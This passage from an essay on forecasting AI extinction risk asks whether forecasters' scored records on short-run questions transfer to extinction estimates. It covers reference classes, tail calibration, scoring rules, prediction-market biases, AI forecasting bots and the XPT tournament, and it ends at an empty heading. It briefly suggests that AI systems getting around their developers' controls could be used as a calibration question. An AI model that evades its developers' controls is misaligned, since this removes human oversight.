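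Eli Lifland, the co-founder who collected the forecasts, didn't put the team's record first either. When he ranked the AI risk forecasts he would defer to, he put first those of individuals who have good judgment in general and have spent "a ton of time" on forecasting AI risk, such as the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. He put Samotsvety's combined forecasts second and those of superforecasters third, but admitted he was biased about the order of those two. He gave little weight to the forecasting site Metaculus, partly because he guessed that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting AI there had put in as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report.

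A reader who commented on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, a forum version of the same post, relied more on the scores. He noted that Lifland alone was about as accurate on Metaculus as the community's combined forecast. Assuming that Lifland's teammates were about as good, he expected the team to beat the community "very comfortably". That is a reasonable prediction about questions that resolve on Metaculus, but to extend it to AI takeover, he would also need to assume that skill on those questions carries over.

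### Probabilities as outputs of a method

Höltgen (2024) offers a theory in *Practical foundations for probability* that explains why a record should matter. He argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method. Someone picks out a few facts about the situation, then applies a predictor, which is any rule that turns those facts into a number. A weather service, for example, measures temperature and air pressure and feeds them into a computer model. Angelina Jolie's doctors noted that she had a particular mutation and looked up how often women with that mutation get cancer.

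Höltgen thinks even the odds in a casino depend on the method used to estimate them. Gamblers usually treat a roulette wheel as symmetrical and give every number the same chance. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the results better than this, and they used it successfully in casinos. A human forecaster's method is harder to describe as a fixed rule, but forecasters also look for regularities in limited information.

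On this account, a single prediction "does not have much meaning on its own". We judge it by the method that produced it, and we judge the method by a set of its predictions. This suits those who cite a forecaster's record to defend an extinction estimate, since they ask us to judge the estimate in this way.

Höltgen also shows when past calibration is evidence of future calibration. If a forecaster answers a large population of questions about whether events will happen, her average error is her average forecast minus the share of the events that happen. For example, if her forecasts average 50% and only 30% of the events happen, her average error is 0.2. We see her answers to only *d* of the questions, and want to know how easily this sample could mislead us about her average error over all of them.

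By an inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, the share of possible samples whose average error differs from the population's by at least ε in a given direction is at most

exp(−*d*ε²/2).

The forecaster with an error of 0.2 can look good, say with an error below 0.05, only if the sample differs from the population by at least 0.15. With 200 questions, this happens in at most exp(−200 × 0.15²/2), or about 10%, of samples. With 500 questions, it happens in at most about 0.4%. A bad forecaster is therefore unlikely to have a long, good record by luck.

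However, this calculation gives every possible sample equal weight, so it applies to a new question only if the record resembles a random sample from a population that includes that question. Höltgen likewise says the result is useful where there is reason to believe the sample is unbiased.

Tournament organisers need questions that will resolve during the tournament or soon after, so the questions they choose are not a random sample of all questions about the future. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports that questions in the competitions that identified the superforecasters looked ahead between a few weeks and several months. Those competitions could not have included a question such as "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?"

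The choice of questions can change how well calibrated people appear. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* describes a long dispute about overconfidence. Many studies found that people were too sure of their answers, and the economists Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler called this perhaps the most robust finding in the psychology of judgment. Others replied that experimenters had chosen too many trick questions, in which the usual clues point to the wrong answer. Sydney is much better known than Canberra, for example, but Canberra is the capital of Australia. When researchers draw questions at random from a natural setting, overconfidence often shrinks or disappears. A forecaster who does well on typical questions could still do badly when the usual clues mislead, as they may for AI extinction.

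Even a random sample could miss a weakness in one small area. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 questions are about the long-term effects of new technologies, and that a forecaster is 40 percentage points too high on those and correct on average on the rest. Her average error over all 10,000 is only 0.4 percentage points. A random sample of 500 questions would contain about five of the 100, too few to reveal the problem.

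### The choice of class returns

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have to decide which past events resemble AI extinction. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Someone evaluating a forecaster has the same problem, because they have to decide which of her past forecasts resemble her estimate of AI extinction risk.

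*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a case from legal philosophy. Alfred attended a rodeo, and we want to know whether he paid or sneaked in. We know that 99% of the crowd sneaked in, but only 10% of the former boy scouts and 33% of the Canadians did. Alfred is a Canadian former boy scout, and we have no data on anyone else who is both. The chance that he sneaked in is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on which group we put him in.

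A forecaster's estimate can belong to several groups in the same way. The overlapping groups below come from a made-up record of 600 forecasts by someone who now gives AI extinction a 0.5% chance.

| Group of past forecasts | Number resolved | Average forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 600 | 30% | 30% |
| Technology, including AI | 80 | 30% | 20% |
| AI only | 20 | 40% | 55% |
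| Forecasts below 1% | 25 | 0.5% | 0% |
| More than ten years ahead | 0 | – | – |
| Forecasts that nobody can grade | 0 | – | – |

If we use her whole record, we should keep her 0.5% estimate. If we use only her technology forecasts, which were too high, we should lower it. If we use only her AI forecasts, which were too low, we should raise it, though eleven events happening when she expected eight could easily be luck. Her forecasts below 1% look fine because none of those events happened, but her probabilities for them add up to only about one eighth, so we learn almost nothing from this.

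She is also forecasting more than ten years ahead, and she has no resolved forecasts at that range. The last row is empty for every forecaster because a scored record contains only graded forecasts. Nobody has had a chance to find her mistakes on ungradable questions, so she has not been able to learn from them.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that this difficulty affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide our reasoning and decisions. He distinguished two versions of it. The metaphysical version is the question of what an event's one true probability is. Hájek thought we could dissolve it by treating all probabilities as conditional. As Höltgen recounts the idea, we can say how likely John Smith is to reach 61 only given facts about him, such as that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with consumption. The epistemological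 version is the question of which of the many conditional probabilities we should rely on, and Hájek conceded that it remains.

The forecaster in the table can be calibrated across all subjects even if his estimates about technology are too high, but a reader judging a single estimate has to choose which of these facts to use.

Höltgen doesn't think this is a real problem. He thinks we should pick a method that is calibrated on the sets we care about. An insurer, for example, cares about its policyholders and can check its predictions against their deaths. Roth and Tolbert also think the problem shrinks when someone makes predictions about many people, for the same reason that Anna and Ben could settle their disagreement about 200 banks. But they accept that it remains for a single individual. Human extinction is a single case too, so neither solution helps much with it.

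Critics can also take the argument too far. Every new forecast differs from the old ones in some way, and if any difference made a record irrelevant, we couldn't trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow. To discount a record, a critic should explain why a particular difference would change the forecaster's errors. The lack of feedback is one such difference, and a lack of evidence to reason from is another.

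Narayanan and Kapoor say they wouldn't believe a highly accurate election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year. Their example relies on the lack of evidence. Election forecasters have polls and past results to work from, and there is nothing comparable for alien landings. But the forecaster in the example also makes her announcement "without any evidence", which would be strange for a good election forecaster and suggests that she isn't using her usual process. Participants in the XPT wrote long explanations of their estimates, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them.

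Narayanan and Kapoor say that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Their spectrum runs from coin tosses to car accidents, where a risk estimate might vary by about 20% depending on the choice of past data, and then to geopolitics. They quote Philip Tetlock's remark that one could treat a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. They place AI extinction well beyond all of these. Studies of how people's judgment carries over from one subject to another can help show how much that distance matters.

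### Evidence on transfer between subjects

The superforecasters' own results are good evidence that some skill transfers. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) explains that the tournaments covered too many topics for anyone to master. The organisers selected the top 2% of participants each year without looking for experts, and the group included lawyers, pharmacists, photographers and mathematicians. If they had just been lucky, they should have fallen back towards the average the next year. Instead they became more accurate, although by then they were also working in better teams. In another study, superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by roughly 30% on the same questions.

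Mellers and colleagues then gave superforecasters, less accurate forecasters and undergraduates some very different tests. In one, participants had to work out whether the Red Team or the Blue Team had sent an intercepted message, and could look at only two of four data logs. Seeing how often each team uses the message's cipher is much more useful than seeing two facts about the Red Team, because the Blue Team may do the same things just as often. Other tests involved medical decisions and updating a probability. The superforecasters did at least as well as the other groups on every standard of judgment tested.

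This makes superforecasters more likely to avoid simple errors of reasoning about AI. It doesn't show that their probabilities would be calibrated, because someone can reason consistently from mistaken assumptions. Mellers and colleagues also cite research showing that meteorologists, bridge players and bookmakers are well calibrated in their own fields, where they get regular, clear feedback. Research on investment managers, judges and politicians has found that their predictions are inaccurate.

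People can be underconfident on one task and overconfident on another in the same experiment. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, 59 participants answered ten general knowledge questions and three reasoning problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. On average, they got 6.64 of the knowledge questions right but thought they had got 5.92, and they got 1.86 of the reasoning problems right but thought they had got 2.41. Their percentage scores on the two tests were similar, so a difference in difficulty can't easily explain the opposite errors.

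There is some evidence that confidence partly reflects a general trait. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* compared 181 people's average confidence on four tasks, two on memory, one on visual perception, and one on planning and control. People who were more confident on one task tended to be more confident on the others, with correlations mostly between 0.21 and 0.39. Correlations in that range mean that confidence on one task predicts 4% to 15% of the variation in confidence on another. Similar confidence across subjects also doesn't imply similar calibration, since a person may be equally confident about two subjects but right about only one.

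The largest body of evidence comes from prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. People often read a price of 75 cents as a 75% chance. Le found that on Kalshi, political events at that price happened about 89% of the time, and weather events about 69% of the time. Someone who had learned from political markets to estimate chances further from 50% than the price implies would make the weather forecasts worse.

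Calibration also varied with the time left before the outcome. Sports prices were close to calibrated during the last two days, but more than a month ahead they were much too close to 50%. Pooling all these trades would hide the differences. Le's results concern crowds of traders, whose membership changes from one market to another, so they don't show how one person's calibration varies. Le also left out prices below 5 cents and above 95, and estimates that about half of the raw variation between groups was noise.

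Researchers who rely on experts usually don't assume that good calibration on one subject will transfer to a distant one. Many use the Classical Model, in which experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. The researchers then give more weight to the experts who did well on the calibration questions. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* describes how the World Health Organization used this method to trace the sources of foodborne disease, with calibration questions from the experts' own field. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* also specifies that calibration questions should be closely related to the questions of interest.

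There is evidence that an expert's past judgments are a useful reference class for new ones on the same subject. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* defends using the Classical Model to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea this century, another question whose answer is decades away. It cites a test in which Eggstaff and colleagues took 62 earlier studies, weighted the experts using some of the calibration questions, and checked the results on the rest, for every possible way of dividing the questions. The commentary presents their results as support for weighting experts by performance instead of equally.

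Suitable calibration questions for AI extinction might cover when AI systems will reach certain abilities, how often they will get around their developers' controls and how governments will respond. A good record on these would be more relevant than one on elections, but it would not cover the last steps, from a loss of control to human extinction, for which there are no closely related questions with known answers.

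### How far to move towards the forecaster's number

Suppose a reader thinks that a forecaster's record may transfer to extinction but isn't sure. Let *r* be the probability that it does. If it does, he should adopt her number, and if it doesn't, he should keep the one he would have had without her. His belief should then be

belief = *r* × (the forecaster's number) + (1 − *r*) × (what he would believe without it).

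| Forecaster's number | Reader's own number | Belief if *r* = 0.9 | Belief if *r* = 0.5 | Belief if *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9.1% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.4% | 5% | 0.86% | 2.7% | 4.08% |

Discrediting a forecaster's 10% doesn't show that the risk is negligible, though people sometimes argue as if it did. As the table shows, a reader who stops trusting the forecaster's record goes back to his own view, which may be 1%, 5% or 30%. The same applies if he doubts a forecaster who says 0.4%. His doubt also doesn't make his own number any better. He can't score it any more than he can score hers, and he may have put less work into it.

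The formula is simple because it makes several strong assumptions:

- **Transfer is all or nothing.** In reality a forecaster's skill might carry over partly, so that her number is informative but needs correcting.
- **The reader's own number is independent of hers.** If he formed his view by reading her arguments, he would be counting them twice.
- **Her number is useless if the record doesn't transfer.** She might still know facts or arguments that he doesn't, which would be a reason to listen to her whatever her record.
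- **The value of *r* doesn't depend on the number she gives.** This is often false, as the alien example shows.

If the reader gave the election forecaster's skill even a 1% chance of transferring to predictions about aliens, then under the formula he should give the landing a probability of nearly 1%. Hardly anyone would, because the announcement makes people think something has gone wrong with her judgment, which lowers *r*.

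The same can happen with AI. Suppose a reader's own estimate is 1%, and before hearing the forecaster's estimate he gives her record a 50% chance of transferring. He thinks she has a 5% chance of giving an estimate as high as 10% if her record transfers, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She then says 10%. By Bayes' rule, *r* falls from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.2, so his new estimate is 2.8% instead of the 5.5% it would have been had *r* stayed at 0.5. This update is legitimate, but a reader who lowers *r* whenever he dislikes an estimate won't learn from forecasters who disagree with him.

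The reader also can't assign a high *r* to everyone with a good record. Suppose, for simplicity, that Samotsvety's 25% and the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% were answers to the same question. At most one of these numbers can be the right one to adopt. If he gives each a 40% chance of being right and leaves 20% for his own estimate of 1%, his combined estimate is 10.4%, almost all of it from Samotsvety's number. Combining the numbers by their odds, as Samotsvety did with its members' forecasts, would give the high estimate less influence.

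Under the formula, a record of doubtful relevance can raise a low belief much more easily than it can lower a high one. If *r* is 0.2, a forecast of 10% raises a reader's estimate from 0.01% to about 2%, a two-hundredfold increase. With the same *r*, a forecast of one in a million lowers an estimate of 5% only to 4%. To lower it below 0.5%, the chance that the forecaster's record transfers would have to be more than 90%, however small her forecast is.

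## Records and very small probabilities

Two forecasters who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 1% and at one in a million differ by a factor of 10,000. Their records could still be almost identical, because forecasters seldom need such small numbers for questions about elections, wars or interest rates. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a forecaster can overstate probabilities below about 1% by orders of magnitude and still score well, so even a very long record would not be enough to tell which of the two to believe.

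A forecasting record can fail to reveal errors in very small probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor exaggerate this weakness. Detecting such errors takes far fewer questions than they calculate, and economists have already detected them in betting markets.

### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer two different sets of questions. In both sets, the true probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. F is therefore the better forecaster. They say that for a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, we would have to score about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

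They give the reasoning in a footnote. Let ε be the lowest probability G will state, here 0.01.

1. G departs from the truth only on questions with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total.
2. On those questions, F's expected score is better by an amount proportional to ε under the logarithmic rule and to ε² under the Brier rule. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is proportional to ε² and ε³.
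3. Individual scores vary by luck, with a variance of about 0.1 under either rule, so the average of *N* scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*).
4. This standard deviation has to be much smaller than F's advantage before anyone can see the advantage. *N* must therefore be of the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score, which is 10⁸, and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which is 10¹².

These are only orders of magnitude. With the constants included, F's advantage is ε²/4 under the logarithmic score and ε³/3 under the Brier score. A 95% chance of detecting it requires about two billion forecasts from each forecaster under the logarithmic score and two trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a systematic overestimate of tail risks is "empirically undetectable".

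### The same questions for both

The huge numbers come from the assumption that F and G answer different questions. Nearly all the luck in their scores comes from ordinary questions, where, for example, an event with a 60% chance doesn't happen. If F's set contains a few more of these upsets than G's, F's tiny advantage disappears.

If F and G answer the same questions, they give identical answers to 99% of them. An upset on one of those worsens both scores equally, so it cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. Only the tail questions still add noise to the difference.

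Take a tail question with true probability *p*. Under the logarithmic score, F gains about ε − *p* on G if the event doesn't happen and loses ln(ε/*p*) if it does. Averaged over all the questions, including those on which the forecasters agree, F's advantage is still ε²/4. But the variance of the difference between their scores is now only about ε²/4 as well, or 0.000025. For a 95% chance that F leads, the advantage must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the average difference:

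ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(ε²/(4*N*)), so *N* = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 10.8/ε².

Under the Brier score, the advantage is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, which gives *N* ≈ 8.1/ε². The choice of scoring rule hardly matters here, though it made a thousandfold difference before.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F and G answer different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| F and G answer the same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |
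| Tail questions among these | 1,080 | 810 |

We can check this by counting events. The true probabilities of the 1,080 tail questions average 0.5%, so about five of the events should happen, while G's forecasts imply about eleven. A tester would usually notice that difference. With so few events, the normal distribution is only a rough approximation. A calculation that avoids it raises the logarithmic figure to about 140,000 questions, of which 1,400 are in the tail.

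Tournament organisers could also skip the ordinary questions, since F and G agree on them. A tournament of about a thousand tail questions would be large but feasible.

### Events that never happen

Testing a forecaster's record doesn't require a perfect forecaster for comparison. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance that none would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so a test at the usual 5% level rejects the forecasts as too high. When none of the events happens, the number needed to reject the forecasts is roughly three divided by the stated probability.

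| Stated probability | Events that must all fail to happen before a test rejects it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million |

A record can show that a forecaster's 1% estimate was too high for a class of events, but 300 cases in which the event didn't happen can't show that the right number was one in a million. If the true probability were 0.1%, there would still be a 74% chance of seeing no events in 300 cases. Establishing that the rate is no higher than about one in a million would take three million cases without an event.

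The test also misses smaller errors. If the true chance is 0.5%, a forecaster who says 1% is too high by a factor of two, but there is only a 22% chance that none of 300 such events happens. The test also requires the events to be independent. Three hundred questions about whether different banks will fail next month may all depend on whether there is a financial crisis, and would then provide little more evidence than one question.

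Underestimates of very small probabilities are easier to detect than overestimates. If someone gives each of 300 events a one-in-a-million chance and one of them happens, the chance of this was only 0.03% if the forecasts were right. A single event can therefore discredit someone who gives very low probabilities, while someone whose probabilities are too high can make hundreds of forecasts before anyone can be confident that they are wrong.

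G's habit explains less about the dispute over AI than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. It could turn one in a million into 1%, but it could produce Scott Alexander's 20% or the AIRO models' 12.3% only if the forecaster combined many small risks. Someone who gives 1% to each of twenty independent routes to extinction gets a total of about 18%, even if the right probability for each route is one in a million.

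### The penalty for a surprise

Suppose that a cautious forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unlikely events and a bold one gives 0.01%. Under the logarithmic score, the bold forecaster gains about 0.01 on the cautious one each time an event fails to happen, but loses 4.6 each time one happens. One event that happens cancels the gains from about 460 that don't. If five of the events happen, the bold forecaster's total penalty is 46.2 and the cautious one's is 33.0. Under the Brier score, their penalties would be almost equal, at 4.999 and 5.000.

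Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic score for tournaments on existential risk, partly because it gives an unlimited penalty to forecasters who call something impossible when it then happens. The instructions to the language models in *AlphaBet* (2026), an AI forecasting system, also forbid them to give a probability of 0 or 1 to any outcome that isn't truly impossible or certain, because confident errors are the most damaging.

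Narayanan and Kapoor think that these lopsided penalties push estimates up. They argue that a forecaster who has only a range in mind should rationally choose a number from its higher end. An example shows how far this is true. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the chance of a disaster is one in a million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is really 1%. Her overall probability of disaster is then about 0.1%. These are her expected penalties under the logarithmic score:

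| Her report | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0138 |
| 0.1% | 0.0079 |
| 1% | 0.0146 |

The higher end of her range is the worst of the three reports. A proper scoring rule rewards reporting the mean, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in another footnote, where they add that her "true belief" might be closer to the median. The mean, 0.1%, is her probability that the disaster will happen and the number she should use if she bets on it, so the scoring rule hasn't distorted her report. The report could still look inflated to anyone who expected the median, because the mean here is a thousand times the median.

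Other pressures could distort a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk. She may care more about avoiding one humiliating miss than about her average score, or may want people to take the danger seriously. Karger and colleagues report that scholars disagree over whether scoring rules should punish underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, since underestimates could do more harm. They themselves oppose the heavier penalty, because they would rather have forecasters give unbiased numbers and let policymakers decide how much weight to put on the worst outcome. They say that if policymakers ignore every risk below 1%, researchers should educate the policymakers and leave the forecasts alone. A good record can't rule out deliberate exaggeration about extinction, because that exaggeration will never lower the forecaster's score as it would on ordinary questions.

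### Human forecasts near zero

The tournaments that made superforecasters famous deliberately avoided questions about very unlikely events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organisers wanted questions of moderate difficulty, so they used events that their question writers thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance. They would not have asked, for example, whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day, because almost everyone would have got it right. Superforecasters earned their reputation on more than 400 questions over four years, but their answers could provide very little evidence of anyone's ability to tell 1% from one in a million. Forecasters can still end up near zero on a tournament question when its deadline is close and nothing has happened, but that mostly requires noticing how little time is left.

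The risk analyst Nassim Taleb and colleagues called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" because it seemed to offer tournaments as a way of assessing extreme risks. Tetlock and his co-authors, in their reply, summarised the objection with an example: slightly better forecasts of next year's temperature are worthless if the forecasters miss a 0.01% chance of a sudden rise of 3°C. They answered that the programme was never meant to assess such risks. But they conceded that nobody had tested whether its methods of selection and training produce teams that can handle tail risks, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefits to fall towards zero as events get rarer. They said that neither they nor their critics know how rare an event must be before the benefits disappear.

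Some evidence suggests that good forecasters' very low probability estimates contain information. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, worked on a study of how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are made less precise. In an account by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, he says that forecasters gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities, and mentions the difference between 5% and 2%. However, 2% is still twice the lowest probability G ever gives.

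Research on judgment in general suggests that people overestimate very small probabilities. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites several studies in which people did this and avoided numbers close to 0 or 1. This is partly an end-of-scale effect. If the right answer is 0.1%, a forecaster can be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points but too high by almost 100, so random errors raise the average estimate.

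Betting markets provide the largest samples, and they show the same error. Bettors pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, a pattern economists call the favourite–longshot bias. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) recounts a study by Ali of more than 20,000 horse races, in which bettors overestimated the chances of horses that were unlikely to win. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found the bias in more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi. Cheap contracts won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees. Whelan adds on his page about the paper that buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents made very large losses on average.

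These studies are good evidence that people can detect overestimates of unlikely events. They covered many thousands of similar bets with known outcomes, and the error was big enough to see. But a category that runs up to 10 cents groups events with a 1% chance with events with a 9% chance. Le's larger study can't separate them, because it left out every price below 5 cents. Prices are also an imperfect measure of belief. Some people enjoy a cheap bet with a big prize, and a trader who thinks a 1-cent contract is worthless has to tie up 99 cents to earn one.

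The Forecasting Research Institute has made plans to study forecasts of very unlikely events. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, explains that these forecasts are hard to elicit because people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but treat it as much larger than it is when asked to think about it. The institute wanted to find out whether well-paid top forecasters could give consistent answers about such events, and accurate ones in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. It was also testing new ways of asking, such as having people say whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

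Testing forecasters on simulated worlds would avoid the shortage of real events, since a computer can run a simulated century a million times. A good score would show that a forecaster can estimate small probabilities when she has the rules of the simulation, but to forecast real events she would have to work out the rules herself.

Karger and colleagues also suggest breaking an unlikely event into a chain of conditional steps, so that forecasters can avoid tiny numbers until the end. Four steps with a 10% chance each give 0.01%, and many forecasters have a record with 10% forecasts. However, the errors multiply too. If the estimate for each step is 1.5 times the true probability, the final estimate is about five times the true probability.

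### Calibration in the tail

A forecaster with excellent overall calibration can be terribly calibrated on very small probabilities. Suppose she gives 9% to 500 events whose true chance is 10%, and 1% to another 500 whose true chance is one in a million. Someone who groups all forecasts below 10% together will expect 45 + 5 = 50 events, and about 50 will happen. She will look perfectly calibrated, even though half of her forecasts are too high by a factor of 10,000.

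Separating the 1% forecasts would solve the problem here, but it is harder to solve when people forecast a quantity, such as rainfall or the number of deaths in an epidemic, and care about extreme values. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the quantity passes a high threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and whether it then exceeds the threshold by as much as they imply. The paper shows that a forecast can be calibrated by the usual definitions and still be miscalibrated for extreme values.

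One of their examples is a "misinformed forecaster", whom we can imagine forecasting rain. Over many days, her forecasts imply the right number of downpours. But her idea of which days are dangerous is unrelated to the actual weather, so the worst downpours usually come on days she forecast as ordinary. The rain then exceeds the threshold by much more than she expected. Similarly, someone could correctly predict the number of wars or epidemics but badly misjudge how likely one is to grow until it kills a tenth of humanity.

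Scoring rules can't fix this. Allen and colleagues cite a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, and they show that using several rules together doesn't help. This is consistent with the calculation in which about 100,000 shared questions are enough to detect G's habit, because G makes a particular error at a particular threshold, and that error worsens the expected score by a fixed amount. The proof is about the far end of a distribution, where an error can be so remote that its effect on the expected score is arbitrarily small.

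### AI forecasters

People would find it tedious to answer thousands of questions about things that almost certainly won't happen. AI systems can do it cheaply, and the best ones are now about as accurate as professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that Metaculus's team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026.

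These tournaments use the same method as the second calculation about F and G, because both teams answer the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* explain that when an event happens, a team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other team's. If the professionals give the event a 60% chance and the bots give it 50%, the professionals score about 18 points.

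The method is sound, but the samples are much too small to measure accuracy in the tail. In spring 2026 the teams shared 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them ran from 4.87 points in the professionals' favour to 2.37 in the bots'. A team with G's habit would lose 0.0025 points per question if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even if every question were a tail question, the team would lose only 0.25 points per question, about the same as the summer gap that Wilson couldn't distinguish from luck.

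The average Brier scores that people quote for AI systems are no more helpful. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters on ForecastBench as of October 2025, before AI systems caught up. A forecaster who says 1% whenever the correct probability is one in a million adds at most 0.0001 to her average score, a two-hundredth of the gap between those two scores.

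Some bots may be forced to forecast like G. Metaculus runs 65 bots of its own on a standard prompt, which requires a final probability between 0 and 100 in the form "ZZ%". A model that takes this to mean whole numbers can't give a forecast between 0% and 1%. If it has also learned never to say 0%, its lowest forecast is 1%. Anyone using a bot's record to support an estimate of a very small probability should first check whether the bot could have given a smaller number.

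To test the tail properly, organisers would need many more questions, which are harder to supply than answers. In the spring tournament, Metaculus released one question every two hours. At that rate, it would need about 23 years of continuous releases to reach 100,000 questions. It could release a thousand tail questions in only 12 weeks, but someone would have to write them, and they would have to be independent of one another.

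The questions would also need unusually reliable answers. Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 spring questions, and its bot makers reported that unusual details in the resolution criteria had caused catastrophic misses. If organisers wrongly recorded a "yes" on one question in every 1,000, one-in-a-million events would seem to happen about once in 1,000 times, and a bot that gave the correct probability would look overconfident.

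Researchers could avoid the wait by asking about past events, but the answers may be in a model's training data or turn up in a search. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) argues that flaws in evaluation have already made claims about AI forecasting less trustworthy. A small leak of answers would distort results most at very small probabilities, where a model with access to the outcomes of a handful of rare events would seem exceptionally good at predicting them.

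A good test of this size would still be useful. Suppose a model gave each of 640 independent events a probability of about 0.47%, the AIRO models' median for an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030. If none happened, we could conclude that the model tends to overestimate probabilities this small. If about three happened, we could rule out a large overestimate on questions of that kind, but not on extinction unless it belongs in the same category. The result would apply only to the model tested, and developers often replace their models within months. We could ask the new model the same questions straight away, but by then the events would be in the past.

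## Evidence on short-run accuracy and views of extinction risk

Researchers can look for evidence that short-run forecasting skill carries over to extinction risk by asking the same people about both. Once the near-term questions resolve, they can check whether accurate forecasters gave different extinction estimates from inaccurate ones. The Forecasting Research Institute planned the XPT partly for this purpose, and by mid-2025 enough questions had resolved for a first comparison.

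### The tournament and its estimates

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. In *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a series of forum posts, the institute counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts swap the two numbers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then debated with others of their own type, then debated in mixed groups, and finally submitted their forecasts again. The institute offered rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations.

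These were the median estimates for events by 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for nuclear weapons is more than seven times as high. People who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from a general attitude to disasters rather than from knowledge of AI.

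The medians are less precise than they look. For total extinction risk, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% confidence interval was only twice the lower end, but a commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that the interval describes the group's median and leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty. The median can be stable even if many individual estimates are far from it. The way the institute asked the question may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey, the public's extinction estimates were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view.

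Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters hardly changed each other's minds in four months of debate, despite incentives to share good arguments. Participants gave some practical reasons in comments on the announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a response, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another wanted live calls instead of comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

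### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

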